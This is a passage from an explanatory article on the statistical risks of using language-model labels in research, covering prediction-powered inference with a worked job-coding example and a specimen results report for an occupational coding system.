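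Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. If the p-value is 0.04 with human labels and 0.06 with a model's, the conclusion counts as wrong even though the two estimates may be almost the same. Error rates were highest near the 0.05 threshold, at almost 70%. But even when GPT-4o found a real difference in the right direction, its estimate of the size was off by 41% on average.

A good score doesn't rule out wrong conclusions. On one task, labels with an F1 of 93% led to wrong conclusions half the time. High agreement between human annotators didn't predict a lower risk, and passing the alternative annotator test didn't guarantee sound conclusions. A model can match people on most items but make its few mistakes mainly in one of the two groups being compared, which shifts the comparison.

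A researcher can easily manipulate results on purpose by choosing the model and prompt. For 94.4% of the comparisons with no difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. Chance partly explains this, with about a hundred combinations to try, but the figure was still 69.7% with only the seven best models. A reader who sees results from one model and one prompt can't tell whether the researcher tried others first.

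*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) shows how much the choice of scoring model can change a result. When eight models scored the same science essays from an experiment on argumentative writing, the estimated effect of the teaching method ranged from 0.11 with Llama-3.1-8B to 0.22 with Gemma-3-27B.

Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the models, prompts and statistical tests before the analysis, and publishing the results for every combination tried. Readers learn more from the range of estimates across several reasonable prompts than from the estimate for the researcher's preferred prompt.

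### Correcting an estimate with expert labels

Prediction-powered inference combines a model's labels for a large collection with expert labels for a small random sample of it. The expert sample shows how far the model is off on average, and the researcher subtracts that from the model's result. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the simplest version, for estimating the share of items with a certain label:

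corrected share = model's share in the large set − average of (model's label − expert's label) in the small sample

where a label counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no.

Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of 10,000 jobs involved manual work. Experts label a random 400 and mark 100 of them (25%) as manual. The model marks 124 of the same 400 (31%) as manual. The experts also marked 92 of those 124, but not the other 32. The model marks 30% of the remaining 9,600 jobs as manual. Its share is 6 points too high on the sample, so the corrected share is 30% − 6%, or 24%.

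The margin of error has two parts, one from the model's share in the large set and one from the correction:

variance = p(1 − p)/n + (variance of the difference between the two labels)/m

Here p is the model's share, n is the number of items without expert labels, and m is the number with them. The first part is tiny when n is large, and the second is small if the model and the experts rarely disagree.

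A more flexible version, which *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes, multiplies every model label by a weight, λ:

corrected share = λ × model's share in the large set + average of (expert's label − λ × model's label) in the small sample

If λ is 0, the model's labels drop out and only the experts' remain. If λ is 1, the formula is the simple version above. In this example, the best λ is about 0.68:

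| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model's labels alone | 30.0% | 29.1% to 30.9% |
| 400 expert labels alone | 25.0% | 20.8% to 29.2% |
| Both, λ = 1 | 24.0% | 20.8% to 27.2% |
| Both, λ = 0.68 | 24.3% | 21.5% to 27.1% |

The model's labels alone give the narrowest interval, but it almost certainly misses the true value. The interval with λ = 0.68 is as narrow as one from about 900 expert labels alone. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for calculating in advance how many expert labels such a study needs.

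The method also works for precision at k. In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Divekar (2026) combined 30 human annotations with judgements from Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model. This reduced the standard error of precision at 4 on a shopping search benchmark from 4.45 to 3.50, the same as about 48 human annotations alone would have given.

The correction needs a random sample, or at least one where the researcher knows each item's chance of selection. If the experts labelled only easy texts, the correction would fit only easy texts. The correction also moves the estimate towards the expert labels, so it reproduces any mistake the experts make consistently.

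Baumann and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about two related corrections for comparisons between groups. Without correction, mixing human and model labels produced false differences 30% to 38% of the time. The corrections lowered this rate, in one case to the intended 5%, but the studies then missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences. Using 1,000 human labels alone did better on average than any method that used a model, with wrong conclusions about 20% of the time. In theory, a well-chosen λ never does worse than the expert labels alone. But the researcher has to estimate λ from the same small sample, and a model whose errors differ between groups adds little information about the difference between them.

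A study that can afford 1,000 expert labels and only needs to answer one question may not need the model. The correction is more useful when expert labels are scarce and the model agrees closely with the experts, as long as the report also gives the estimate from the expert labels alone.

### A specimen report

The table below reports OPERAG's results. The intervals treat the jobs as independent, so they are slightly too narrow. The error types cover only the 84 confusions that the paper lists. The paper doesn't report the number of invalid replies or whether anyone revised the prompts after seeing AsiaLymph scores. A complete report would include both.

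| What to report | OPERAG on AsiaLymph |
| --- | --- |
| Task | One ISCO-88 code per job, at the most detailed level the description supports |
| Sample | 36,062 jobs in their natural mix, with 389 different codes; 117 jobs without an expert code left out |
| Experts | Two centres coded each job separately from the Chinese; a third coder settled disagreements |
| Human agreement | 51% to 56% between pairs of centres, before the third coder's decisions |
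| Model | Qwen3-14B, compressed to 4 bits, temperature 0.6, majority of five runs |
| Items used to revise prompts | Not stated |
| Top-1 hit rate | 41.4% (40.9% to 41.9%) |
| Top-2 hit rate | 55.8% (55.3% to 56.3%) |
| Top-3 hit rate | 62.4% (61.9% to 62.9%) |
| Accuracy of the final code | 42.6% (42.1% to 43.1%) |
| Macro-F1 | 0.39, with 55 codes at zero |
| Error types, as shares of all jobs | Too broad 3.9%, too specific 3.5%, wrong category 11.9%, not sorted 38.1% |
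| Invalid answers | Prompted again until valid; number not stated |
| Exposure estimates, all jobs | 89.9% to 98.6% correct, depending on the hazard |
| Exposure estimates, exposed jobs | 72.7% to 97.7% correct, depending on the hazard |
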